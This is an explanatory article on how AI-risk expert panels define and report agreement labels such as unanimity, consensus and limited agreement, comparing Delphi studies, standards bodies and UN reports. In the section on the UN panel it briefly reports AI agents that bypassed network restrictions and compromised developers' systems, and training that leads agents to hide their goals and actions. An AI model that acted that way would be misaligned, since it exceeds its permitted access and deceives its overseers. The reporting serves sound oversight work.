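# Agreement labels in expert panel reports on AI risk: unanimity, consensus and limited agreement

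## What an agreement label is

An agreement label is a word or phrase, such as "unanimity", "consensus" or "limited agreement", that an expert panel attaches to one of its judgements to show how much the members agreed on it. Panels that assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often use these labels but do not always define them.

Take an invented example. A panel of 12 experts has to judge this statement: "It is more likely than not that, before the end of 2030, a cyberattack run mainly by AI systems will cut off electricity to at least 100,000 people for a day or longer." Nine members accept it, two reject it and one abstains. The panel could publish that result in any of these forms:

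- a vote count: "9 accept, 2 reject, 1 abstains"
- a label: "Consensus"
- a sentence of prose: "Experts broadly agree that AI-driven attacks on power grids are a serious prospect this decade"

The count keeps most of the information, though it leaves out why two members objected. The label is much shorter, but only as informative as its definition. The prose is the easiest to read and the least useful. It omits the figure of 100,000 people and the phrase "more likely than not", and a reader could not tell from it whether nine members agreed or seven, or whether the panel voted at all.

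### The parts of a reporting protocol

A reporting protocol is the set of choices that determines how panel members' opinions become a published label. It has five parts: the panel, the statement in its fixed wording, the ratings, the rule that turns ratings into labels, and the published definition of each label. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has all five. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on how severe each of 24 kinds of AI risk is, who is most vulnerable to it and who is responsible for dealing with it.

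An agreement label describes only the people on the panel. Saeri and colleagues admitted anyone with two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Experts rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility only for the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, fewer than the headline figure of 272. The United Nations' standing scientific panel on AI is smaller and more formal, with 40 members. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, and no nationality has more than two seats.

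The statement that a label applies to needs fixed wording because members who answer different questions cannot agree or disagree with each other. Saeri and colleagues showed every participant a standard definition of each of the 24 risks before the rating began, but this did not always work. The risk "AI welfare" concerns harm to AI systems themselves, yet when the experts rated who was responsible for it, some were thinking of harm to humans. The researchers left those ratings out of their figures.

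Ratings can be as simple as accept or reject, but many panels use a scale. Saeri and colleagues used a five-point scale from "not at all vulnerable" to "extremely vulnerable", plus a "don't know" option. For severity, they had each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

The label also depends on the rule for assigning it. Suppose the invented panel defines "consensus" as acceptance by at least 80% of the members who took a position. Nine out of 11 is about 82%, so the statement gets the label. If the rule counts all 12 members, the share drops to 75% and the statement loses the label, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a good reason to settle the rule before anyone sees the ratings. Other rules are based on how closely the ratings cluster. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point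 of the median (the middle rating) and more than 60% to fall exactly on it.

The last part, the published definition, is easy to get slightly wrong. In their results, Saeri and colleagues explain the consensus mark as 90% of ratings within one point of the median. They give the second condition, that more than 60% of ratings fall on the median itself, later in the methods section, so someone who reads only the results will think the test was weaker than it was.

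### Delphi studies

Saeri and colleagues collected their ratings through a Delphi study, a method that panels in many fields use. Members anonymously rate the same items several times, and between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. After each of the first two, participants received charts of everyone's ratings and the written comments, without names, and could revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three.

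Anonymity makes it harder for members to defer to the most senior person in the group or follow the majority. Exchanging reasons clears up disagreements that exist only because two people read a definition differently. A Delphi study can still end with its members far apart, although *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a way to gather consensus from a panel. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Whether or not the members converge, the last round leaves the researchers with a set of ratings, and they still need a rule for turning those ratings into a label.

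### Agreement, probability, evidence, confidence and endorsement

Agreement is how many members of a panel accept a statement, or how close their ratings are to one another. It is easy to confuse with several other things in the same reports.

All 12 members of a panel could agree that some disaster has a 2% chance of happening, so unanimity does not mean that an event is likely. An average probability also does not show that experts agree. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts gave an average 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths) by 2030 from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. Individual experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the average does not show that they agreed on a figure anywhere near it.

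Strength of evidence is how much good data bears on the statement, and a panel could be unanimous whether there is a lot of it or little. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is now robust empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media, while much of the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

Confidence is how sure the panel is that a statement is correct, given both the evidence and the agreement. Every member might accept a statement while feeling only fairly sure of it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has separate scales for evidence, agreement and confidence.

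Endorsing a report means supporting it as a whole, not necessarily agreeing with every sentence, so a panel's member list doesn't show who agrees with a particular finding. The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states at the front of its *Preliminary Report* that the text represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member is expected to endorse every point.

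### Why panels judge AI risk

Many AI risks can't be estimated from past records the way an insurer estimates the risk of house fires, because nobody has such records. Saeri and colleagues note that cybercrime has precedents that can partly anchor an estimate. AI misalignment (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and extreme concentrations of power have no historical base rate, meaning no known frequency of past cases. For risks like these, asking people who know the field is one of the few ways to get an estimate.

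Other kinds of evidence exist, but they go out of date quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, so a careful study of what models could do in early 2025 soon describes models that newer ones far outperform. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that much of the important research appears outside peer-reviewed journals because the field moves so fast, and that private companies guard much of the crucial data.

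Bengio and colleagues report that developers leave much of what they know about their models undisclosed, including the training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders cannot easily check the work by repeating it, since building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A panel can fill some of these gaps by including people with first-hand experience of the systems, but the people who know most about unreleased models probably work for the companies that build them.

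Governments deciding whether to regulate AI face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may be useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. Expert panels are quicker than legislation. The UN's panel published its first report in July 2026, five months after its members were appointed, and Saeri and colleagues completed their three rounds of ratings in a single autumn.

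Agreement does not make a panel right. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are specialists in AI risk with no track record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI risk than other experts. They also cite research in which domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of good predictions) did. A panel's agreement is informed opinion at a certain date, which may be the best thing available where data are scarce.

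### Why use a label at all

Agreement labels are most useful when a report has too many results to read one by one. For a single statement, it is probably better to print the vote count alone, since it holds more information than a label. But Saeri and colleagues asked about the vulnerability and responsibility of seven types of actor, and the vulnerability of 14 industry sectors, for each of 24 risks. That comes to 672 results, and few people will study 672 charts. Marking the results that reached consensus helps readers see patterns. Where the median rating of an actor was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the results met the test for consensus, compared with only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The experts mostly agreed about which actors were most vulnerable but disagreed about the middle of the scale.

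An agreement label needs a definition, because without one the same word can cover very different votes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a survey of AI experts ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). It includes among its points of consensus that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which 77% of the sample believed, and that advanced AI systems will develop drives to preserve themselves, which 51% believed. It also includes the claim that future AI systems may deserve moral consideration, which had 57% support and is called a "moderate consensus". Readers can see these differences because the survey gives the percentages. Without them, "consensus" could mean anything from about three-quarters of the experts to barely half.

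Panels do use agreement labels without giving numbers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its executive summary welcomes "a high level of expert agreement" on research priorities but gives no count. That phrase would fit a vote of 95% and could just about fit one of 70%. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, carries a notice that it represents "a majority consensus". The newer UN panel chose "a broad consensus" and added almost the same caveat about individual members. "Broad" may mean more support than "majority", but neither phrase comes with a figure, so there is no way to know.

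When a label doesn't specify how many experts agreed, the public may well imagine a bigger majority than the panel had in mind. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, most of whom had a university degree, rated scientific conclusions as more credible and more widely applicable than scientists did. The study did not test phrases like "experts agree", so this inference assumes that people read such phrases the same way they read research findings.

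## What unanimity, consensus and limited agreement can mean

Committees were using the words "unanimity" and "consensus" in different senses long before AI panels existed. The most exact definitions come from organisations that set technical standards or internet policy, where a committee's agreement can decide whether a rule takes effect. AI panels can borrow these definitions, but they mostly judge what is true, whereas a standards committee chooses what to do, and people can go along with a choice without changing their beliefs.

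### Unanimity

In its strict sense, unanimity means that everyone accepts a decision. An older draft of the process rules of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, required that "all individuals in the set support the decision", so a single abstention was enough to prevent unanimity.

In its loose sense, unanimity means that nobody objects. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain names, sets out five agreement labels in its *GNSO Operating Procedures* for the working groups that draft domain-name policy. The top label, "full consensus" or "Unanimous Consensus", applies "when no one in the group speaks against the recommendation in its last readings".

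Take the invented panel of 12 experts again, and its statement that an AI-run cyberattack will probably cause a large blackout, lasting at least a day, before the end of 2030. If ten members accept the statement and two abstain, the result is unanimous in ICANN's sense but not in W3C's. If three accept and nine say nothing, a chair who follows ICANN's wording could still call that unanimous, since nobody spoke against it. The nine silent members may all agree, or they may have stopped paying attention. *Consensus in Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2024) points out that even the chair sometimes can't tell which.

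For AI panels, a better definition of unanimity is probably that every member who took a position accepted the statement, as long as the report also gives the number who took none. AI risk covers so many fields that abstaining is often the honest choice. If an economist abstains on a question about power grids, that is no reason to doubt the answer.

Some voting rules exclude more than abstentions. When national standards bodies vote on a draft standard, the joint rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also exclude any "no" vote that comes without technical comments (ISO/IEC, 2026). If eight bodies vote yes, three vote no without comments, and one abstains, the official count is 8 to 0. This rule gives objectors a reason to explain themselves, which is sensible when the aim is to improve a draft, and ISO/IEC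 do not call the result unanimity. If an AI panel with the same votes applied this rule and reported "unanimity", readers would not learn that a quarter of its members had voted no.

Recusals raise a similar problem. A member who recuses does not vote on a statement because of a conflict of interest. Imagine that three of the 12 members work for AI developers and that the statement is "Developers' current safety tests are inadequate". If everyone votes, the three employees reject it and the other nine members accept it. If the employees recuse themselves, the result is nine out of nine, and the panel is unanimous. The recusals may have removed three biased votes or the only people who had seen the tests. If the report writes "Unanimity (9 of 9, 3 recused)", readers can at least ask which it was.

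Nobody can fairly count absent members on either side, because they may not have heard the discussion or read the final wording. ICANN tries to avoid this problem by holding its calls for consensus on a mailing list, where every member can respond, and not only in a meeting. Participants in a Delphi study can also miss some rounds, as 58 of Saeri and colleagues' experts did. If participants in the minority are more likely to drop out, the last round will show more agreement than the original group had.

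Unanimity also gets harder to reach as a panel grows. Suppose that each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a statement. The chance that all *n* members accept it is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- 12 members: 0.95¹² ≈ 54%
- 40 members: 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%
- 100 members: 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The statement is equally well supported in all three cases. For a panel of 40 to be unanimous as often as the panel of 12, each member would need a 98.5% chance of accepting it. Requiring only a fixed share of members to accept, such as 80%, avoids this problem. With the same 95% chance per member, a panel of 12 meets that threshold about 98% of the time and a panel of 40 meets it more than 99.9% of the time.

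Real panel members have read many of the same papers and heard each other's arguments, which makes unanimity more likely than if they voted independently. If all 40 always voted as a block, they would all agree with the statement 95% of the time. For a real panel of 40, the chance is probably somewhere between 13% and 95%, and it is hard to know where. A large panel may therefore be unanimous because the case for the statement is overwhelming, or because the members influenced each other a lot.

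A small unanimous panel can be weaker evidence of wide support than a large panel with one dissenter. Suppose 12 of 12 experts accept a statement on one panel and 39 of 40 accept it on another. If both panels were random samples of the same profession, a standard estimate called Laplace's rule of succession (add one to the acceptances and two to the total) would put support across the profession at 13/14, or 93%, for the small panel and 40/42, or 95%, for the large one. Expert panels are not random samples, so these percentages are only illustrative, but a report that calls a result unanimous should also give the size of the panel.

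### Consensus

Some definitions of consensus depend on how many people agree, and others depend on what happens to the objections. A panel can meet one kind of definition and not the other. Suppose 10 of the 12 members accept the blackout statement, but the two who reject it are the panel's only grid engineers. They argue that operators could restore power by hand within hours, so a day-long blackout is unlikely, and nobody on the panel answers them.

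If consensus means acceptance by at least 80% of the members who took a position, the panel reached it, with 83%. The result also seems to fit ICANN's definition, "a position where only a small minority disagrees, but most agree", which sets no numerical threshold. Counting is simple and hard to manipulate, but it gives the two engineers no more weight than any other two members.

ISO/IEC use a definition from an older document, Guide 2, which describes consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". The opposition matters only if it comes from "any important part of the concerned interests". The definition also requires the committee to try to consider every party's views and to resolve conflicts between their arguments. A note adds, "Consensus need not imply unanimity." Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, repeats the definition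 in its entry *consensus* (2013), and Nottingham quotes almost the same words from a European Union regulation on standards.

Nearly every phrase in the Guide 2 definition calls for judgement, which ISO/IEC leave to the committee's leaders. Opposition is "sustained" if people express it at minuted meetings, an important part of the concerned interests maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The leaders decide case by case who the concerned interests are. The chair of the invented panel might reason that a statement about blackouts obviously concerns grid operators, that only the two engineers know grid operators' work, and that the opposition is therefore sustained. The chair would then have to try in good faith to resolve it, but would not have to succeed. ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". When there is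 doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds majority may be enough to move it forward.

Under this definition, one chair could call a ten-to-two vote consensus while another might not. But the definition also makes it harder to ignore two dissenters who know the most about the subject. An AI panel that adopts it also has to decide what "concerned interests" means. Standards committees bring together parties with something at stake, such as manufacturers and their customers, but members of a scientific panel are supposed to speak for themselves. The phrase could refer to fields of expertise, industries or the people at risk, and a report should specify which.

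W3C gives individual objectors more power. In its older draft, consensus requires support from a substantial number of people and no formal objections. A later version, which Nottingham quotes, requires "no sustained objection from anybody in the set". Either engineer could therefore prevent the panel from claiming consensus. The chair could still move on, but would have to record the decision as one with dissent. Nottingham worries that treating any dissent as a lack of consensus can teach a group to avoid dissent.

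The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a tradition of "rough consensus". According to *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), a chair can declare rough consensus once the group has genuinely considered each objection and can explain why it has an answer or is not serious enough to stop the work. The number of people on each side does not determine whether there is rough consensus.

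In one example, 100 participants support a new protocol, and a handful warn that it will congest the network, but nobody replies to the warning. Resnick concludes that there is no consensus, not even a rough one. In the other example, a working group with about six active experts settles on a well-understood algorithm. One of them prefers a more elegant algorithm, loses the argument, and recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues from the same company, to write in support of it. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Resnick thinks the chair can still declare consensus for the well-understood algorithm, though it would be "rough in the extreme".

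By the IETF's standard, the invented panel does not have consensus, because nobody answered the engineers' objection. Now suppose another member shows that attackers could destroy large transformers, which take months to replace, and the rest of the panel finds this a good answer. The panel then has rough consensus, even if the engineers still disagree and the vote is still ten to two. A reader who saw only the vote count would miss this change.

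This weakness of counting doesn't mean AI panels should stop counting. The IETF avoids votes partly because it has no formal membership, so anyone could bring in extra supporters. A panel with 12 named members does not have this problem. Engineers can also build a protocol and see whether it works, but a forecast about 2030 may have no decisive answer for years, so it is much harder for a chair to judge that an objection has been dealt with. An AI panel should probably publish the count and also adopt Resnick's requirement that objectors get a reasoned reply.

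Resnick also lists cases that would look like agreement in a vote but are not consensus. Sometimes nobody objects to a proposal because nobody cares about it. Sometimes a tired minority gives up and tells the others to do what they want. Two people may trade, each dropping an objection to the other's proposal, which leaves the group with two unsolved problems.

### Believing a statement and accepting it for the panel

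When members vote for a statement, they may believe it, or they may only be willing to let it stand as the panel's view. Philosophers disagree about which of these a group belief requires. On the "simple summative account", described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. Margaret Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, argued that people don't normally talk about group beliefs this way. On her "joint acceptance" model, a group believes something when its members together accept it as the group's view, whatever they think privately.

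Suppose the 12 members have to give a single probability for the blackout. Four think it is about 30%, four think 50% and four think 80%. They all agree that the report should say "about 50%". Only four of them believe that figure, so on the summative account the panel does not believe it. On Gilbert's account it does, because all 12 accepted the figure as the panel's own. The label "consensus" would fairly describe what the members agreed to publish but would mislead readers about what they believe.

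Joint acceptance suits practical decisions. Nottingham describes how the group that standardised HTTP/2, a protocol for sending web pages, did not know enough to settle a few questions and reached a consensus to abide by a coin flip. Everyone accepted the result, but the coin gave nobody a reason to think the chosen option was better, so a panel could hardly use the same method to forecast blackouts.

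*Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) raises a philosophical version of the same worry. It points out that Gilbert describes group belief as a commitment to do something together, which makes it sound like something other than genuine belief. Shokri proposes an account closer to what individuals think, in which a sufficient majority of the members must believe the statement in light of considerations tied to the group, and must also believe that most of the others do. The four members who believe in 50% would not be enough to meet this condition.

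Expert panels sometimes jointly accept a position that not all of their members hold. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, John Beatty (2006) studied geneticists who in the 1950s had to decide the maximum acceptable dose of radiation, and found that concerns about credibility and authority shaped how they negotiated a common position. In passages quoted in the blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement*, Beatty considers why committees withhold their disagreements. They may think the public is better off hearing one voice, or they may want to protect their status as experts.

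A panel can remove most of this ambiguity by asking its members both "Do you believe this statement?" and "Do you accept it as the panel's position?" In the blackout example, the report could then print "accepted by 12, believed by 4". Without the second figure, a word like "consensus", or the UN panel's "broad consensus", could mean either belief or acceptance.

Many readers will also think of scientific consensus, which is agreement across a whole field. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, describe it as the endpoint of a process in which researchers replicate results and several methods converge on the same answer. They think there is no such consensus yet on what impact AI can have. A panel could still quickly reach consensus on part of that question, so "consensus of the panel" is a safer phrase than "scientific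 consensus".

### Limited agreement

"Limited agreement" is the vaguest of the three labels. Imagine that an energy ministry is deciding how much to spend on backup power, and reads that the panel reached "limited agreement" on the blackout statement. Any of these results could lie behind the label:

- Three members accept the statement and nine reject it. Most of the panel thinks the statement is wrong, and the ministry could reasonably spend the money on something else.
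- All 12 members accept that an AI-run attack will probably cause a large blackout, but only four think it will last a day. The ministry has good support for preparing for short blackouts, perhaps with more batteries in hospitals, and much less for stockpiling fuel.
- Six members accept the statement and six reject it, all of them firmly. The ministry needs to know what divides them. If the security researchers are all on one side and the grid engineers on the other, each group may know something that the other doesn't.
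- Three members accept the statement, one rejects it and eight abstain because they feel unqualified to judge. Three out of four looks like solid support, but it comes from only four people. The ministry should find a panel that knows more about power grids.

Each of these results could have its own label. ICANN already uses "strong support but significant opposition", "divergence" and "minority view" for results below consensus, and ICANN (2026) kept all three in a draft revision of the procedures. Separate labels would have stopped the ministry from treating an evenly divided panel like one that didn't know enough to judge.

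Finer labels are harder to apply, though. ICANN acknowledges in its procedures that, even after several rounds of discussion, a chair may be unable to decide between neighbouring labels such as "consensus" and "strong support but significant opposition". The chair can then take a poll, but members often disagree about what its questions or results mean. A longer list of labels can also still group different results together. ICANN uses "divergence" both for irreconcilable differences and for cases where nobody has a strong view, so the third and fourth results in the ministry's list could share a label. On a panel of 12, one changed vote could also move a statement from one narrow category to the next.

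A simpler solution is to keep one label and add a few words and the count, for example "limited agreement: evenly split, 6 accept, 6 reject" or "limited agreement: 8 of 12 felt unqualified to judge". Readers learn only one term and still get the information that should affect what they do.

### A test for any set of labels

A good scale of agreement labels gives every possible result exactly one label, and a reader can work out from that label roughly what the result was.

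The organisers can check the first part before anyone votes. If members can accept, reject or abstain, a panel of 12 can produce only 91 different counts, and a panel of 40 can produce 861, so the organisers can easily list them all and see which labels apply. On ICANN's scale, at least one count would fit two labels. If three members support a proposal and nine stay silent, the result fits "full consensus" because nobody has spoken against it. It also fits "minority view", which ICANN uses for a suggestion from a few people that the others neither support nor oppose.

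A plain scale of "unanimity", "consensus" and "limited agreement" gives odd results in two cases. If all 12 members abstain, the result counts as unanimity, because it is technically true that every member who took a position accepted the statement. The organisers can fix this by setting a minimum number of members who must take a position. If all 12 reject the statement, it fails the test for consensus and gets the label "limited agreement", even though all the members agree that it is wrong. ICANN has a label for this, "consensus against", which a panel on AI risk could copy.

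The second part of the test depends on how many results share a label. Suppose that all 12 members vote, that consensus requires 80%, and that the panel uses "consensus against" for statements that at least 80% reject. "Consensus" can then only mean 10 or 11 acceptances, so a reader loses very little by not seeing the count. "Limited agreement" could mean 3 to 9 acceptances, so the count is most useful beside that label.

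## How AI risk panels report agreement now

No AI risk panel seems to have published a scale that defines "unanimity", "consensus" and "limited agreement" together. Each panel chooses how to report agreement, so one may use a single phrase for its whole report while another rates agreement on every result.

The table compares the UN's scientific panel, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, and two surveys. For one statement from each, it shows what a reader can find out about how many experts accepted it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 ways of reducing AI risks. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about the levels of risk or capability at which an AI company should have to act.

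| Source | Example statement | How it reports agreement | What a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking | "A broad consensus", for the whole text | Nothing about this statement in particular |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Widespread use of AI would significantly reduce employment and wages | A description of two opposing views | Experts disagree, in unknown proportions |
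| Saeri and colleagues, on vulnerability | AI users are extremely vulnerable to the centralisation of power | "Consensus", with a published test | At least 90% of the experts who rated this chose "highly" or "extremely" vulnerable |
| Saeri and colleagues, on severity | Dangerous AI capabilities have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 | An average, with no label | The average, but not how many experts were close to it |
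| *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | Outside audits of AI models before release would reduce the risks | A percentage | More than 60% agreed in each of four areas of risk |
| *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* | Companies should publicly disclose that they have breached a threshold | "Most participants agreed" | Probably more than half agreed |

The surveys do better at reporting agreement partly because researchers who collect ratings already have the numbers and only need to publish them. Experts who write a report together can finish it without voting on any sentence, so they would have to organise a separate vote to get those numbers.

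### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document "international scientific consensus and disagreements". The disclaimer at the front of its *Preliminary Report* claims a broad consensus among the panel's own 40 members, who "affirm their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral" is probably a slip for "unanimous". If so, some members disagree with some of the findings, but the disclaimer gives no numbers or topics.

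A disclaimer like this can be perfectly honest and still cover an even split. Suppose that a report contains 100 statements and that each of the 40 members rejects five of them. Every member accepts 95% of the text, so all 40 can sincerely affirm their broad agreement. There are 200 rejections in total, and they could fall in very different ways:

- If they fall evenly, each statement has 38 supporters and two opponents.
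- If 20 members all reject the same five statements, and the other 20 all reject a different five, then 90 statements have unanimous support and ten have split the panel in half.

Those ten are probably the ones that a government most needs to know about, and the disclaimer would be the same in both cases.

The panel lists seven areas where the evidence is too weak for it to draw confident conclusions yet. One is whether the time that AI saves on individual tasks will add up to productivity gains for whole economies. The panel explains that forecasts differ widely because forecasters make different assumptions about how fast companies will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. This is a good short account of a disagreement among researchers. The other six entries describe where evidence is thin or missing, which 40 people can easily agree on.

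Some readers take the disclaimer to mean more than it does. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and develop it. He describes the definition as "representing the consensus of 40 experts". That may be true, but the panel had warned that it did not expect any member to endorse every point, so some members may not endorse the definition, and a few might even share his objection. Nobody published a count of how many members endorsed the definition, so he could only attribute it to all 40.

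In September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the panel's page on the brief, that summer AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

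The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), introduces the main conclusions with "the Panel finds". One fairly modest conclusion is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. A more alarming one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It would be a little surprising if 40 experts from different fields agreed equally on both, but the press release gives no count of how many supported either one.

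### Did the panel smooth over disagreement?

A week after the *Preliminary Report* came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accused the panel of presenting "a smoothed broad consensus" when its mandate also covers disagreements. They consider disagreement normal among 40 experts from many disciplines and regions, and think that making it visible is much of the point of having an independent panel. They ask the panel to publish the threshold for consensus, the way it handles minority positions and records of its deliberations. Where members disagree, they want the report to set out the competing views and the basis for each. (They also want members to declare their financial interests.)

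One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended creating the panel. That body's report carried the notice about "a majority consensus", also without a figure. This doesn't weaken the criticism, but it suggests vague notices are common in UN reports on AI and didn't start with this panel.

The word "smoothed" implies that members disagreed about important things and that the panel left this out. Outsiders can't show that this happened without records of the deliberations, and the panel did describe a disagreement in the field in at least one place, the passage on productivity forecasts. But the critics' argument requires only that a reader can't tell a finding that all 40 members accept from one that 25 accept, which is clearly true.

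Tucker and colleagues also raise a problem that agreement labels would not solve. They think the report gives much more attention to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk than to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. This emphasis resembles the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, and the critics can't tell whether it reflects a considered judgement or simply who was on the panel. All 40 members could accept every sentence and still disagree about which topics deserved the most space. To address this, a panel could poll its members on what matters most, much as Saeri and colleagues asked their experts for their top three concerns, and publish the results.

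The panel had little time, so it would be unfair to expect it to have polled 40 people on hundreds of separate claims by July. It wrote the report in the three months after its first meeting in March 2026, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. It calls the report preliminary, plans to consult more outside experts, and expects to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

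The defence is weaker for the main findings. The report covers seven domains, so the panel's staff could have sent every member one headline finding from each and asked them to accept, reject or abstain. That would have produced 280 answers, seven from each member, and the results would fit on half a page. The short deadline also doesn't help the governments that use the report. The panel released it on 1 July, less than a week before a UN meeting in Geneva where governments were to hear its findings.

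*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a set of recommendations written before the panel existed, proposed a more explicit procedure. A committee of experts would draft the annual report, and an advisory council would review it and could add footnotes with dissenting opinions. The council would aim for consensus on the final text but could approve it by a two-thirds majority.

A published threshold of this kind is useful even if nobody publishes the votes, because readers would know that at least two-thirds of the council had approved the report. The footnotes would show what some of the other council members objected to. However, the proposal gave the council this role partly to encourage political support, and a scientist on the drafting committee who disagreed with a finding might still have nowhere to say so.

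### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government commissioned the report after the AI Safety Summit it hosted in 2023. A panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations advises him on it.

The UK government notice *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel and principles and procedures* (2024) summarises the report's written procedures for handling disagreement. The report should acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees, and present the debate objectively. The people working on it should try to reach a consensus, and if differences remain, the report can include dissenting views.

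The report has a duty to describe disagreement in the field ("should"), but recording dissent among its own contributors seems to be optional ("can"). If an edition contains no dissenting notes, a reader can't tell whether all the contributors agreed or some disagreed without anyone adding a note. A sentence such as "No contributor asked to record a dissent" would settle the question with almost no effort.

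The notice is also unclear about whether the consensus must be among the experts who write the text, the advisers from governments and international organisations, or both. An adviser might be content with a cautious sentence that several of the writers think is too weak.

The 2026 edition describes the disagreement about jobs, as it has a duty to do. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) reports that some experts expect new jobs to make up for the ones AI destroys, while others argue that widespread adoption would significantly reduce employment and wages. Five months later, the UN panel found that current research does not allow a clear conclusion about the effects on labour markets, and listed the subject among its gaps in the evidence.

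Both descriptions can be true, but the one in the *International AI Safety Report* is probably more helpful to a labour ministry. The UN panel's version shows that more research is necessary, while the report also shows what the ministry might have to prepare for. Neither version shows whether the experts are split about equally or one side is a small minority, and a ministry would surely plan differently in those two cases.

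According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 edition states that AI progress up to 2030 could level off, slow down, remain steady or accelerate dramatically. More than 100 experts worked on the report, and nearly all of them could accept that statement because it covers almost every possibility. An expert who is 90% sure of rapid acceleration and one who is 90% sure of a slowdown can both sign it. So agreement on a list of scenarios is very weak evidence of what the contributors expect.

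### Which results reached consensus in the Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues give readers much more to work with. They applied their test for consensus to the five-point ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, and marked the results that met it in their charts. The results that reached consensus were mostly about who is very exposed, who is hardly exposed, and who should act:

- AI users, and people whom AI affects indirectly, such as employees subject to AI decisions, had a median vulnerability of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. Most of these results reached consensus.
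- Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, had a median vulnerability of 2 for most risks, also with consensus. The exceptions included environmental harm, and weapons and cyberattacks.
- Developers of general-purpose AI had a median responsibility of 4 or 5 for nearly all risks. Most of these results reached consensus, especially for malicious use and for failures of AI systems' safety.
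- Among industry sectors, the experts agreed that information is very vulnerable to disinformation and loss of privacy, and national security to dangerous AI capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks. They also largely agreed that accommodation is one of the least vulnerable sectors.

The list of results that reached consensus depends on which version of the test the researchers applied. Saeri and colleagues give a stricter version in their methods section, a looser one in their results, and a third in a supplementary file, which requires more than 50% of ratings to fall on the median instead of more than 60%. The chart captions use the looser version, which has only the 90% condition.

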